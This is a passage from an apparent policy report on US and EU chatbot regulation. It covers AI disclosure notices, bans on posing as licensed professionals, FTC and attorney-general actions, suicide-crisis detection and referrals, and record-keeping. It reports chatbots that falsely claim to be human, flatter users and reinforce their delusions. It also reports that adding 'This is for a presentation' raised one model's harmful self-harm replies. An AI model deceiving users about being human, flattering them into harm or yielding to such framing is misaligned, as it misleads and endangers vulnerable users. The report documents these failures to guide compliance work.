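The provider of a text chatbot can put an AI label beside the input field and repeat it in the greeting. The wording "You are talking to an AI system, a computer program that cannot feel emotions" would probably satisfy California, New York and the EU. The European Commission doesn't accept a disclosure that appears only in the terms and conditions or in hidden metadata. It also rejects a vague word such as "assistant" and a purely technical statement that the system uses LLMs.

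A voice product needs a spoken disclosure at the start of the call, because the Commission doesn't consider a distinctive tone enough by itself. The software should play the disclosure in full even if the caller talks over it. The guidelines also suggest reminders in longer calls, particularly after an interruption or when the system changes roles, for example from booking an appointment to discussing symptoms.

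Many app companies use a supplier's model through an API, which lets their software send text to the model and receive a reply. The supplier often can't see the app's screen or tell how long a user has been chatting, so the app company has to build the label and the timer. The law also generally makes this the app company's duty, and Article 50 doesn't explicitly apply to general-purpose models.

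The model's answers depend on both its supplier and the app company. An app company might instruct the model to be "Maya, 24, from Chicago" and never to break character. The model may then claim to be human even though its supplier trained it not to. The supplier can train the model to ignore such instructions and can prohibit them in its contract, but the app company still has to test the finished product.

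AI agents, which carry out tasks such as making bookings, also deal with people who never chose to use them. When an agent emails a restaurant, the Commission wants it to disclose that it is an AI and whom it is acting for. If a provider can't predict when its agent will interact with a person, it should instruct the agent to identify itself wherever such contact is reasonably likely.

### Why a timer is easier to verify than an answer

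Ordinary software can time the notices. The server records when a session starts, sends a fixed message every three hours, and logs that the app displayed it. A tester can move the clock to just before and just after the three-hour mark and check that the message appears only after it. An auditor can also check the number of notices in the logs, because a session of *L* hours should contain 1 + ⌊*L*/3⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down. A seven-hour session should contain three notices, one at the start, one after three hours and one after six.

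No such check exists for the model's answer to "are you human?". Users ask it in many languages and spellings, sometimes after hundreds of messages of roleplay, and the model may answer differently each time. If one conversation in 500 at the example provider includes the question, users ask it in 200,000 conversations a week. A model that answers honestly 99.9% of the time would claim to be human in 200 conversations a week.

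The provider can add a classifier that detects when a user asks whether the chatbot is human and triggers a fixed answer. If the classifier catches 95% of cases and its misses are unrelated to the model's errors, the 200 false claims fall to ten. But the classifier and the model will probably fail on the same unusual phrasings, so more than ten would remain. Under the EU guidelines, providers should also disclose that the chatbot is an AI when a user seems confused about it but hasn't asked, and the classifier would miss those cases.

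### Whether reminders help

A provider can prove that a reminder appeared without knowing whether it helped users. The Commission warns of "banner blindness", in which people stop noticing a message they see too often. That makes it sensible not to repeat notices every few minutes, but it doesn't establish how often chatbot users need them.

Reminders that a companion chatbot is a program could help someone who has begun to believe it is alive. They might also hurt a lonely user who already knows this and feels worse each time the app reminds them. A provider could test this by randomly assigning adults to get reminders every hour or every three hours, then comparing what they believe about the chatbot, how lonely they feel and how long they stay. It would need to stop the experiment if either group showed signs of harm.

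Few users will see a three-hour reminder. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average. That average could still include a small group of very heavy users, the people the rule is meant for.

### Posing as a therapist, doctor or lawyer

Several companion-chatbot laws prohibit a chatbot from presenting itself as a mental health professional. At least eight other state laws, including those in Illinois, Nevada and Utah, deal only with mental health chatbots. Tobey and colleagues report that Colorado's restrictions also cover other licensed professionals, including health care providers, dietitians and attorneys.

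Suppose a 40-year-old who takes sertraline, an antidepressant, asks whether ibuprofen is safe for back pain. If the chatbot replied, "As your doctor, I think that's fine," it would break a rule like Colorado's by claiming to be a doctor. The advice would also be careless, because taking the two drugs together can raise the risk of bleeding. Without claiming any professional status, the chatbot could instead explain that risk and suggest asking a pharmacist who knows the user's other medicines.

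A third reply is harder to classify: "From what you've told me, you should halve your sertraline." The chatbot doesn't claim a title, so a ban on false representations may not cover the reply. But the chatbot is making a treatment decision for a particular person, so laws against practising medicine without a licence might apply. From July 2027, if the user were 15 and in California, Adam's Law would also require the operator to take reasonable measures to prevent such a reply, because the law covers attempts to diagnose or treat a child whether or not the chatbot claims a title.

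Testers should score the professional status a chatbot claims separately from the advice it gives. They should also check the interface, since the name "Dr. Maya" beside a picture of a white coat can suggest a licence before the chatbot has written anything. A disclaimer in the terms of service would do little to correct that impression.

### How a company can deceive without breaking an AI statute

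Under Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. A company must also have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. A company that makes a claim without evidence can therefore break the law even if the claim later turns out to be true.

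A company can deceive customers by leaving something out, even if everything it says is accurate. For example, it might advertise study hours like ChatGPT's while knowing that pupils can leave them by deleting a prefix. Parents would probably want to know that before relying on the feature.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has applied these rules to AI products unrelated to companionship. It settled with Workado over a tool meant to distinguish human writing from AI writing. Workado advertised 98% accuracy, but the FTC's complaint cited independent testing that found 53% on general text, when guessing would be right about 50% of the time if the two kinds of text were equally common. The FTC also finalised an order against DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". According to the FTC's complaint, DoNotPay had never tested whether its service performed as well as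 a human lawyer.

Both cases concerned a company's advertising, which is easier to judge than a chatbot's millions of replies. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson told MLex (2026) that the FTC would use its existing powers over deception, unfairness and false advertising rather than invent legal doctrines for chatbots. In December 2025 the FTC set aside an order against Rytr, whose AI tool people had used to write fake reviews, saying that the complaint unduly burdened innovation. The FTC is thus more likely to act against a provider for a false claim about its chatbot than for selling a tool that others misuse.

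The commission opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025 under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand information for a study without accusing anyone of an offence. ConsumerAffairs' *FTC probes AI ‘friendship’ chatbots for risks to kids* names the seven companies questioned as Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and X.AI. The commission asked, among other things, how they use disclosures and advertising to inform users and parents about risks and intended audiences, according to Tech Policy Press' *FTC Opens Inquiry into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children*. Such studies usually take about five years, but Ferguson said in June 2026 that he expected to publish this one in 2027. He wanted to understand the market before suing companies in it.

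In a separate, faster-moving investigation, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each on 14 October 2026, Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop*. The FTC asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, as well as marketing materials. Together, these would let the agency compare what each company told customers with what its staff knew. A spokesperson confirmed to CBS News that the commission is looking for possible consumer protection violations, but the subpoenas don't establish that either company committed one.

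### The letter from 42 attorneys general

State attorneys general had already tried to extend consumer protection law from advertising to chatbots' replies. In a letter of 9 December 2025 to 13 companies, the Attorneys General (2025) warned that "sycophantic and delusional outputs" might violate existing state law. The recipients included OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic, Apple, and companion app makers such as Replika and Character Technologies. The attorneys general of Pennsylvania, New Jersey, West Virginia and Massachusetts led the group, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General in Letter* (2025). California's attorney general did not sign the letter.

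The letter attributes sycophancy partly to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give replies that people rate highly. It describes deaths, psychosis and sexual conversations with children, and quotes a chatbot telling a user, "No, I'm not roleplaying—and you're not hallucinating this".

The attorneys general relied on existing duties to warn users of risks, avoid marketing defective products, refrain from unfair or deceptive practices, and protect children's privacy online. They called sycophantic and delusional replies "dark patterns", meaning designs that impair people's ability to choose freely. They added that some replies, such as those encouraging suicide, might be crimes, and that giving mental health advice without a licence is illegal.

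A claim of unfairness may fit sycophancy better than a claim of deception. Under federal law, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. Users can't easily avoid flattery they don't recognise. But a state would have to prove that the chatbot's replies caused the injury, which is difficult when a user was already ill.

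"Delusional output" is a much weaker concept. The letter defines it as any output that is false or likely to mislead, including human-like statements. A wrong date for a battle would count, although it would rarely be material enough to be legally deceptive. "I'm REAL", another reply quoted in the letter, could be highly material to a user about to travel to meet the chatbot.

The letter made 16 demands and asked the companies to commit to them by 16 January 2026. Several concerned information for users:

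- a warning about harmful outputs, permanently visible on the screen where the user types
- prompt notice to anyone exposed to a potentially harmful sycophantic or delusional reply
- publication of safety test results before release
- a public log of incidents and corrections, with response times such as 24 hours for high-risk outputs

Other demands dealt with management. Companies were to test models before release, recall products they couldn't fix, allow independent audits, and keep revenue goals out of safety decisions. They were also to name the executives responsible and base staff performance reviews partly on safety.

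The permanent warning goes further than the notice laws of California, New York or the EU. To notify everyone exposed to a harmful reply, a provider would need a workable definition of harm. If the example provider treated every false statement as potentially harmful, and 1% of its conversations contained one, it would send a million notices a week, and users would soon ignore them.

The companies' formal replies don't appear to be public, so it is unclear whether any company accepted all 16 demands. Google and Character Technologies had not responded to press questions when Friedman (2025) covered the letter in *Tech Companies Should Curb ‘Sycophantic and Delusional’ AI Outputs, Attorneys General Say*.

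In June 2026 a group of attorneys general asked OpenAI for documents about its activities, and the company said it would "engage constructively" (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI is facing investigation from a group of state attorneys general*). Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, the same month. Eight more states filed separate suits on 14 October. Five of them, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Montana and West Virginia, had signed the letter. The eight states allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust and then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions and giving dangerous medical advice (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, also made an ordinary deception claim, saying that OpenAI calls ChatGPT safe when it isn't.

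OpenAI responded that no system can be perfect and that it had built "industry-leading" protections for young users. Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026) reports that the states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards. If they win on ChatGPT's replies alone, the letter's theory will become law in those states, but a win based only on OpenAI's safety claims would leave that theory untested.

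### Checking "safe for teens"

Suppose the example provider's marketing team wants to advertise its chatbot as "safe for teens". The reviewer should first find out what parents understand by the phrase, preferably by showing the advertisement to some of them. Many would take it to mean that the chatbot will recognise their child as a teenager and won't seriously harm them.

The reviewer then compares each meaning with the company's results. Suppose the teen version failed in six of 30,000 test conversations about self-harm, or one in 5,000. If minors hold 5 million conversations a week and one in 1,000 concerns self-harm, the chatbot fails about once a week. The company's age classifier also misses 5% of minors, so 25,000 teenagers use the adult version. If that version failed 60 times in the same test, it failed at ten times the teen version's rate.

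| Wording | What parents would understand | Do the results support it? |
|---|---|---|
| "Safe for teens" | No teenager will come to serious harm | No: about one failure a week, and 25,000 teenagers without the protections |
| "Blocks harmful replies about self-harm" | The filter catches every such reply | No: six got through in the test |
| "Fewer harmful replies about self-harm in teen accounts" | The teen version does better than the adult one | Yes: 6 failures against 60 |
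| "Industry-leading teen protections" | Competitors' products are less safe | Not without tests of competitors' products |

The third wording still needs a qualification, because a parent may assume that every teenager gets the teen version. The provider could add, in the same size of type, that the protections work only on accounts it identifies as belonging to someone under 18. OpenAI already cautiously describes its teen safeguards as "designed to reduce exposure" to harmful content. Even that implies they do reduce exposure, so the company needs a comparison of this kind.

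The reviewer should keep the advertisement, the test results and the reasons for approval together. The reviewer should also repeat the check whenever the model changes, because an update can make an accurate claim false while the advertisement is still running.

### Costs and open questions

Two engineers paid $250,000 a year each could build the notices and timers in a month, for about $42,000. Testing the chatbot's answer to "are you human?" in 30,000 ten-message conversations would cost roughly $1,000 at the token prices used earlier. Reviewing 200 marketing claims a year would cost $200,000 if a lawyer and a safety analyst together spend five hours on each, at $200 an hour. A survey of how parents read the main claims might add $50,000. The total of about $293,000 is 0.05% of the example provider's revenue. Twenty days of violations in New York could cost roughly the same, since the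 maximum penalty under Article 47 is $15,000 a day, according to Morrison Foerster.

Roleplay is the least settled part of the disclosure rules. If an adult asks a chatbot to play a ship's captain and then asks in character whether the captain is human, "yes" may be part of the story or an express claim to be human. A provider can have the chatbot step out of the story to answer, though this annoys some users. The same problem arises under the professional rules when a nursing student asks the chatbot to play a doctor for practice.

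The law firm Fox Rothschild warns that businesses using another company's chatbot may also be liable for its harmful outputs. A retailer that repeats its supplier's claim that a chatbot is "safe for all ages" should therefore ask for the test results behind the claim and check that the supplier tested the chatbot with the retailer's own instructions.

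## Detecting and responding to users in crisis

A provider has to work out from the conversation who may be in danger before it can help a suicidal user, whereas it can show every user the same notice that they are talking to a machine.

### What the laws require

California's SB 243 requires operators to publish a protocol that includes referring any user who expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm to a crisis service, such as a hotline or text line. From 1 July 2027, operators must also send the state a yearly report that gives the number of referrals and describes their protocols. The law doesn't allow the report to include anything else, so the state won't learn from it how often an operator's detector is wrong.

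Oregon's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026), which takes effect in 2027, has more detailed rules. The chatbot must give contact details and a link for the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline, the national US hotline. It may offer users under 25 a youth peer-support line instead. The operator must also use "clinical best practices and expertise" to decide how the chatbot responds if the user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after the referral. The act doesn't identify those practices. Colorado and Georgia also require escalation procedures for repeated or severe signs of crisis, according to Tobey and colleagues.

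From 1 July 2027, Adam's Law also requires an operator to act when it determines that a child poses a "credible and imminent threat" to their own life or safety. It must either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child streamlined access to 988 or an equivalent helpline. Senator Steve Padilla's *A Victory for Children*, a press release from the bill's authors, lists notice to a parent as a requirement. The bill text on GovBuddy lets the operator choose the helpline instead, and the helpline is the only option for a child without a linked parent.

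If the operator knows from a child's conversations that the child has died or seriously self-harmed, it must still notify a parent where practicable. Unlike the first duty, this one has no exception for notices that would put the child at risk of serious harm.

### From a message to a hotline

Suppose a user asks for help with a job application and adds, "not that I'll be around to start." A classifier scores the message, along with earlier parts of the conversation, for risk of suicide or self-harm. If the score exceeds a threshold, the provider's software can show a hotline, change the instructions the model receives, or send the conversation to another model or a human reviewer.

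| Step | What happens | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | A classifier scores the conversation | It misses hints or mistakes fiction for a real plan |
| Threshold | A high enough score triggers a response | Set too high, it misses users; set too low, it floods reviewers |
| Reply | The model gets new instructions, or another model takes over | The reply is cold, or the new model lacks earlier context |
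| Referral | A banner or message shows a crisis service | The number is for the wrong country, or the user ignores it |
| Review | A trained person reads the conversation | The reviewer is too late or misjudges the danger |

Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported that OpenAI had begun routing some conversations with signs of acute distress to reasoning models, which spend longer on a request before answering. OpenAI said these models apply its safety guidelines more consistently. Anthropic's published protocol describes a banner on Claude.ai that directs users to crisis services in their region. ThroughLine, a company that maintains a network of helplines, supplies the listings.

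A provider can set a low threshold for showing a banner, since one shown by mistake is a small annoyance, but an alert to a parent can do real damage and needs much stronger evidence.

The model can also catch cases that the classifier misses. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) audited 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot. A language model searched them for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and clinicians then reviewed the conversations it flagged that Ash's safety classifier had not. They confirmed 80 misses. In 77 of these, Ash's conversational model had offered crisis resources. The other three concerned self-harm. Four of the six researchers work for Ash's maker. A general assistant may also do worse than a chatbot designed for mental health.

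An app company that rents a model through an API can't assume that these layers come with it. *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* (Cantor, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in February and March 2026, putting the 30 clinician-rated questions from McBain and colleagues' earlier study to each model 100 times through its consumer website and 100 times through its API. The models directly answered 4.6% of the very-high-risk questions on the websites, but 24.8% through the APIs. The API tests used no system prompt, so an app with careful instructions would probably fall in between. As the operator, the app company must supply any missing protection.

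### Where detection fails

People often hint at suicidal thoughts without stating them. One Ash user devised a code of symbols and colours for self-harm and levels of suicidal danger. When the user later wrote only in the code, the safety classifier didn't react. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) cites a study in which DeepSeek-R1 responded appropriately to 96.1% of explicit expressions of suicidal thoughts but only 51.9% of implicit ones.

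Fiction causes the opposite mistake, because a novelist writing about a suicide uses many of the same words as someone planning one. Anthropic shows its banner to both, and to users who want to help someone else. Such a broad trigger is reasonable for a banner but would be a poor basis for calling a parent. Users can also disguise a real request. When Stamatis and colleagues added "This is for a presentation" to prompts about suicide and self-harm, harmful replies rose from 12.7% to 58.1% for the model Kimi K2 but fell from 29% to 23% for GPT-5.2.

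Distress that escalates slowly is even harder to handle. Peart and colleagues worked with three community mental health support workers on nine scenarios involving depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. In each, a user asked for everyday help over 21 messages. The user also gave five signs of distress, such as poor sleep or loss of appetite, either all in the last message or spread across the conversation. Two of the support workers set the minimum acceptable response to each scenario, and a language model graded more than 7,400 conversations against those standards.

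| Model | Met the standard, signs together | Met the standard, signs spread out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% |

When the signs were spread out, the support workers barely lowered their expectations, but every model responded more weakly. The researchers used APIs with reasoning switched off and no system prompt, so the results don't reflect the companies' classifiers and banners. They also tested for a broader kind of care than the law requires. California's referral duty applies when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm, not when a user only mentions bad sleep and skipped meals. Peart and colleagues suggest that companies concentrate on explicit crises partly because responses to explicit statements are easier to test and defend.

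In May 2026, OpenAI introduced a feature to address risk that builds gradually. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of danger that the model can use in later conversations for a limited time. In OpenAI's tests, its latest updates improved safe responses by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 39% across separate conversations. OpenAI didn't publish the starting rates, so these percentages don't show how often the model still fails.

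There is much less evidence on languages other than English. Peart and colleagues wrote their test conversations in English, in the voice of a single user. A detector's overall score can hide poor performance in another language. If a detector catches 90% of at-risk users who write in English but 60% of those who write in Spanish, and one in ten at-risk users writes in Spanish, it catches 87% overall. A provider should therefore measure detection in each language separately, with clinicians who speak it.

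### How good the replies are

In October 2025 OpenAI reported that clinicians who compared 630 responses to difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm found 52% fewer undesired answers from its new GPT-5 model than from GPT-4o. In Anthropic's own tests of its late-2025 models, results depended on conversation length. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages with clear risk but in only 86% of longer scenarios, up from 56% for its predecessor, Opus 4.1.

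Caution can also make a reply worse. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a research review, describes one study in which only 4% of replies to suicide-related questions contained evidence-based prevention content. In another, chatbots sometimes showed crisis resources in lower-risk situations but missed obvious high-risk situations. Cantor and colleagues' measure has a related weakness. It counts any substantive answer as direct, so it groups answers about a method, which can be dangerous, with answers to "I am having suicidal thoughts. What advice do you have for me?", which may be what the person needs.

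The disagreement among OpenAI's clinicians wasn't unusual. Peart and colleagues cite a study in which three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies and agreed poorly, because some prioritized safety while others prioritized keeping the person engaged or cultural context. A provider that hires one clinician to write its protocol therefore gets one of several defensible approaches.

### How many users are at risk

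OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that about 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent. With 900 million weekly users, 0.15% is about 1.35 million people a week, according to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI warned that its estimates could change significantly as its methods improved.

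The Ash audit has newer data, from September and December 2025. Clinicians reviewed 600 randomly chosen conversations and found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six, or 1%. With so few cases, the true share could plausibly be between 0.5% and 2%. A higher rate than ChatGPT's is unsurprising, since people use Ash specifically for their mental health. The measures also differ, because OpenAI counted users with signs of planning or intent, while the audit counted conversations and included self-harm without suicidal intent.

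### What human review would take

If OpenAI's rate holds for the example provider, 15,000 of its 10 million weekly users are at risk. If its detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, it flags 13,500 at-risk users and 99,850 others, so about 88% of its alerts are false. At five minutes per alert, the review takes 9,446 hours a week, the work of about 236 full-time staff.

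The assumed error rate of 1% is per user, so the error rate per conversation must be much lower. Each user has ten conversations a week on average, so a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of conversations would flag nearly 10% of harmless users. To flag only 1% of those users, it can wrongly flag only about one conversation in 1,000. The language model used in the Ash audit wrongly flagged five of 594 conversations, or about one in 119. Detection is easier for a general assistant because most of its conversations are about things like spreadsheets and recipes, but the example provider still needs a detector with a much lower error rate.

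A second, slower model could check the alerts before human reviewers see them. The table is based on the assumptions that this model keeps 90% of the correct alerts and 5% of the false ones, and that each reviewer costs $80,000 a year.

| Who gets a human review | Users at risk flagged | Others flagged | Users at risk not reviewed | Staff | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone the detector flags | 13,500 | 99,850 | 1,500 | 236 | $18.9 million |
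| Only those the second model also flags | 12,150 | 4,993 | 2,850 | 36 | $2.9 million |

The second model saves $16 million a year, but each week 1,350 more people at risk go without a human review. They can still get a hotline and a more careful reply, because neither needs a reviewer. The staffing figures are minimums because they exclude time for breaks, training and holidays, all of which reviewers need when they read about suicide all day. Alerts also arrive at night, so a provider that wants to answer within an hour needs staff around the clock.

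The classifier itself costs less than full review. If each check costs the same as one by the flattery filter for minors, checking all one billion weekly replies costs about $5.2 million a year.

State law doesn't require human review of every alert. For Adam's Law, the example provider could have people review only alerts about its 50,000 Californian minors. At the same rates, the detector would correctly flag about 68 minors at risk each week and mistakenly flag 499 others, and reviewing them all would take roughly one person working full-time. Without review, if 30% of those flagged have a linked parent, the provider would send parents about 170 alerts a week, of which 150 would be mistaken. Preventing most of those mistakes is worth employing one reviewer.

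### Alerting a parent, a friend or the police

OpenAI alerts parents of linked teenagers to signs of acute distress. Tech Times UK reported only two parent alerts across 450 prompts in the Youth AI Safety Institute's disputed test of ChatGPT. Adults can also choose someone for OpenAI to alert, according to the company's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). If the system detects a serious concern about self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user it may notify this contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person. A small team of trained reviewers then decides whether to send the contact a short message, which contains no transcript. OpenAI aims to complete these reviews in under an hour.

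The feature helps only people who set it up beforehand. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reports that neither its reporter nor several other users had seen it mentioned in the app. A new user who asked about it by voice was told at first that it might belong to another app, and it didn't yet work in voice mode. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention center at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that companies should ideally offer it to everyone before an emergency. Psychologist Jennifer Lockman pointed out that people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden, which could make them reluctant to name anyone.

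Alerts can also discourage people from speaking openly. In an experiment that Peart and colleagues describe, people who thought a computer was interviewing them reported less fear of disclosing personal matters than those who thought the interviewer was human. A teenager who knows that a parent may get an alert could stop mentioning suicidal thoughts or move to a chatbot with no safeguards. A hostile family could also learn of a teenager's sexuality from an alert, or an abusive parent could learn that the child has been talking. A short message reduces these risks, but a parent will still ask what prompted it.

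Neither California's nor Oregon's law requires an operator to call the police about a suicidal user. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy. Police could save someone in immediate danger if the provider knows where they are, but it may have only an email address and a rough location. Officers at the door can also frighten a person in crisis or make the situation worse. If the example provider called the police about everyone its second model flagged, nearly 5,000 of the 17,000 police visits a week would be mistakes. A provider should involve the police, if at all, only after a trained person has read the conversation and tried to reach the user.

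Even trained people can't reliably identify imminent danger. Peart and colleagues cite a study of 1,538 people who died by suicide within a year of contact with mental health services. Staff had judged 88% of them to be at low or no immediate risk at their last contact. A reviewer with five minutes and a transcript has far less information. Adam's Law applies only if the operator "determines" that a threat is credible and imminent, and it doesn't specify what happens if a careful reviewer misjudges the threat.

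### Whether a hotline referral helps

A referral helps only if the person uses it and gets useful support. Sophie Rottenberg, 29, died by suicide in February 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. ChatGPT had recommended 988, but it is unclear whether she contacted the service. Wilcox told NPR that people who intend to die need a connection to someone trained in assessing suicide risk, which a chatbot's suggestion doesn't provide. One case can't show how often referrals work, but this one shows that a provider can make the required referral without the user getting help.

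*Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment*, a review of 11 studies, cites one in which 48% of the commercial chatbot apps tested failed to direct suicidal users to emergency services.

The streamlined access in Adam's Law could work better than a printed helpline number, because a child who can reach a counsellor with one tap has fewer chances to give up. Anthropic also offers a digital safety plan, which it describes as a short personal plan for getting through moments when suicidal thoughts arise. To test whether such changes help, a provider could randomly show users in crisis one of two referral designs, both with a working helpline, and compare how many people make contact. It would need the helpline's cooperation to learn whether callers got through, and the callers' consent to ask how they were afterwards.

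### Measuring suicidal thoughts and counting referrals

California requires "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation" but doesn't define them. Oregon's and Hawaii's laws use the same term. In medicine, the term could mean a validated questionnaire that asks patients directly about suicidal thoughts. A classifier instead infers those thoughts from remarks made for other reasons, so evidence that the questionnaire works doesn't show that the classifier does. Anthropic calls its approach evidence-based and cites in-house expertise, outside partners and established frameworks, but its protocol gives no error rate for its detector.

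A provider could make a stronger claim by comparing its detector's results with clinicians' judgements of the same conversations. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) used a similar design to validate a safety test. A psychologist and two counsellors independently rated 90 simulated conversations without knowing which chatbot they were reading, and four language models then served as judges. A provider should also use real conversations, as the Ash audit did.

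Counting referrals has its own problems. An early version of SB 243 would have required a count of how often suicidal thoughts came up, whether the user expressed them or the chatbot prompted them, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. Under the enacted law, operators count how often they issued a referral notification. If a banner appears 12 times in one conversation and the model mentions 988 in five of its replies, the operator might report one referral, 12 or 17. A banner shown to a novelist writing about suicide may count too, even though the law requires a referral only for users who themselves express suicidal thoughts or self-harm.

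The law also doesn't specify whether to count only referrals made in California. If the example provider sends one referral a week to each user its detector flags, it issues about 590,000 a year to Californians and 5.9 million nationally. Most go to people who aren't at risk. A company's total could be lower because its detector flags fewer people by mistake or because it misses more people in danger, so comparing totals would reveal little about which company protects its users better.

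According to the law firm Miller Nash, Oregon and Washington require operators to publish their counts online. California's Office of Suicide Prevention will post the figures it receives. Operators have little time to choose a counting method, because California's first reports, due from July 2027, cover "the preceding calendar year". Read literally, that means 2026, so an operator that hasn't been counting this year may be unable to reconstruct the number.

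## Logging and keeping records

A provider can count its crisis referrals only if its software recorded them at the time. It also needs records to prove that it showed a notice, applied a parent's settings or tested a new version. But a stored conversation is personal data, which the user may ask the provider to delete and an opposing lawyer may ask to read.

### What to record and why

None of the chatbot laws gives providers a complete list of records to keep. The retention periods below are suggestions, except that Adam's Law sets the period for audit files and requires providers to keep some conversations about self-harm for at least three years.

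| Record | What it is for | How long to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation text | Finding out what the chatbot wrote | 30 days in the provider's logs; in the user's own history until the user deletes it |
| Model and prompt version | Reproducing a fault and finding other users it affected | Life of the product plus five years |
| Classifier scores and thresholds | Explaining why the system did or didn't act | 30 days; two years for alerts |
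| Notices shown | Proving disclosures and counting referrals for yearly reports | Two years |
| Settings changed | Establishing who relaxed a child's protections | Life of the account plus two years |
| Staff decisions | Explaining why a reviewer did or didn't alert a parent | Three years |
| Test and audit files | Child safety audits | Life of the product plus five years |

To establish what a particular user read, a provider needs the text of the conversation as well as the model's version number, because rerunning the same version may produce a different reply. An app company that rents its model should log the supplier's exact version identifier, because the supplier may update the model without changing the product's name.

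Providers can easily keep poor records of staff decisions. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary logs of inputs, outputs, timestamps and errors miss many failures in how people and AI systems share work, such as confusion over who should check a result. For example, a log might record that a classifier raised a crisis alert at 21:42 and that a reviewer closed it at 21:58, but not whether the reviewer read the conversation.

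### A sample log entry

Suppose that in September 2027, a 15-year-old in California tells the chatbot about a plan for suicide. A reviewer judges the danger to be real and alerts a linked parent. The software then writes this entry.

| Field | Entry | Later question |
|---|---|---|
| Time of alert | 14 September 2027, 21:42 | How quickly did the provider respond? |
| User | u-7f3a, a random identifier | Did the same user trigger earlier alerts? |
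| Conversation | c-91d2, reply 18 | Where is the text, if an investigator needs it? |
| Age bracket and source | 13 to 15, from the device signal | Did the children's rules apply? |
| Model and prompt | Model 4.2, teen prompt 31 | Which other users had this version? |
| Self-harm score | 0.93, with a threshold of 0.80 | Why did the system raise an alert? |
| Notices shown | AI notice at 21:08, crisis line at 21:42 | Did the app display what the law requires? |
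| Settings | Memory off, one-hour limit, parent linked | Were the defaults on, and was there a parent to alert? |
| Staff decision | Reviewer 207 read all 18 replies; alerted parent at 21:58; reason: stated plan | Who decided, and on what evidence? |
| Retention | Preserve until at least 14 September 2030 | When may the provider delete the record? |

The entry contains none of the conversation itself. An engineer can therefore investigate a badly set threshold without reading what the child wrote.

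### What Adam's Law requires providers to keep

From 1 July 2027, according to the text of the act on GovBuddy, an operator must preserve records of a child's conversations if it gives notice under the act's rule on credible and imminent threats, or if it knows from the conversations that the child has died or seriously self-harmed. The duty covers any record of a conversation that indicates serious self-harm or a risk of it. The operator must keep these records for at least three years in a "usable and exportable form", and may not delete the child's account while the account is associated with any of them.

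The duty can cover earlier conversations, because a chat from the previous week may also indicate risk. When an alert goes out, the provider therefore has to search any records it still has for that child. If its logs expire after 30 days and the child has deleted the older chats, only the last month of chats may remain.

The wording leaves at least two gaps. An operator that chooses the helpline option for an imminent threat has arguably given no "notice", so the preservation duty may not apply. The duty also may not apply if the operator learns of a child's death from his mother's email rather than from his conversations. In both cases the provider should preserve the records anyway. A company that reasonably expects a lawsuit must impose a litigation hold, which means it stops routinely deleting relevant evidence, and a child's death after conversations about suicide is an obvious reason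 to expect a lawsuit.

The act also requires operators to keep the documentation an auditor reasonably needs, and the full audit report, for as long as the chatbot is deployed plus five years. If the example provider runs a chatbot for four years, it must keep the first risk assessment for about nine. The end of that period is less clear for a product that the provider updates every month and never withdraws. A cautious provider would keep the documentation for every version until five years after the whole product closes. Where it can, it should base that documentation on simulated conversations and aggregate figures, to avoid keeping real children's chats for a decade as audit evidence.

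### Why EU logging duties miss most chatbots

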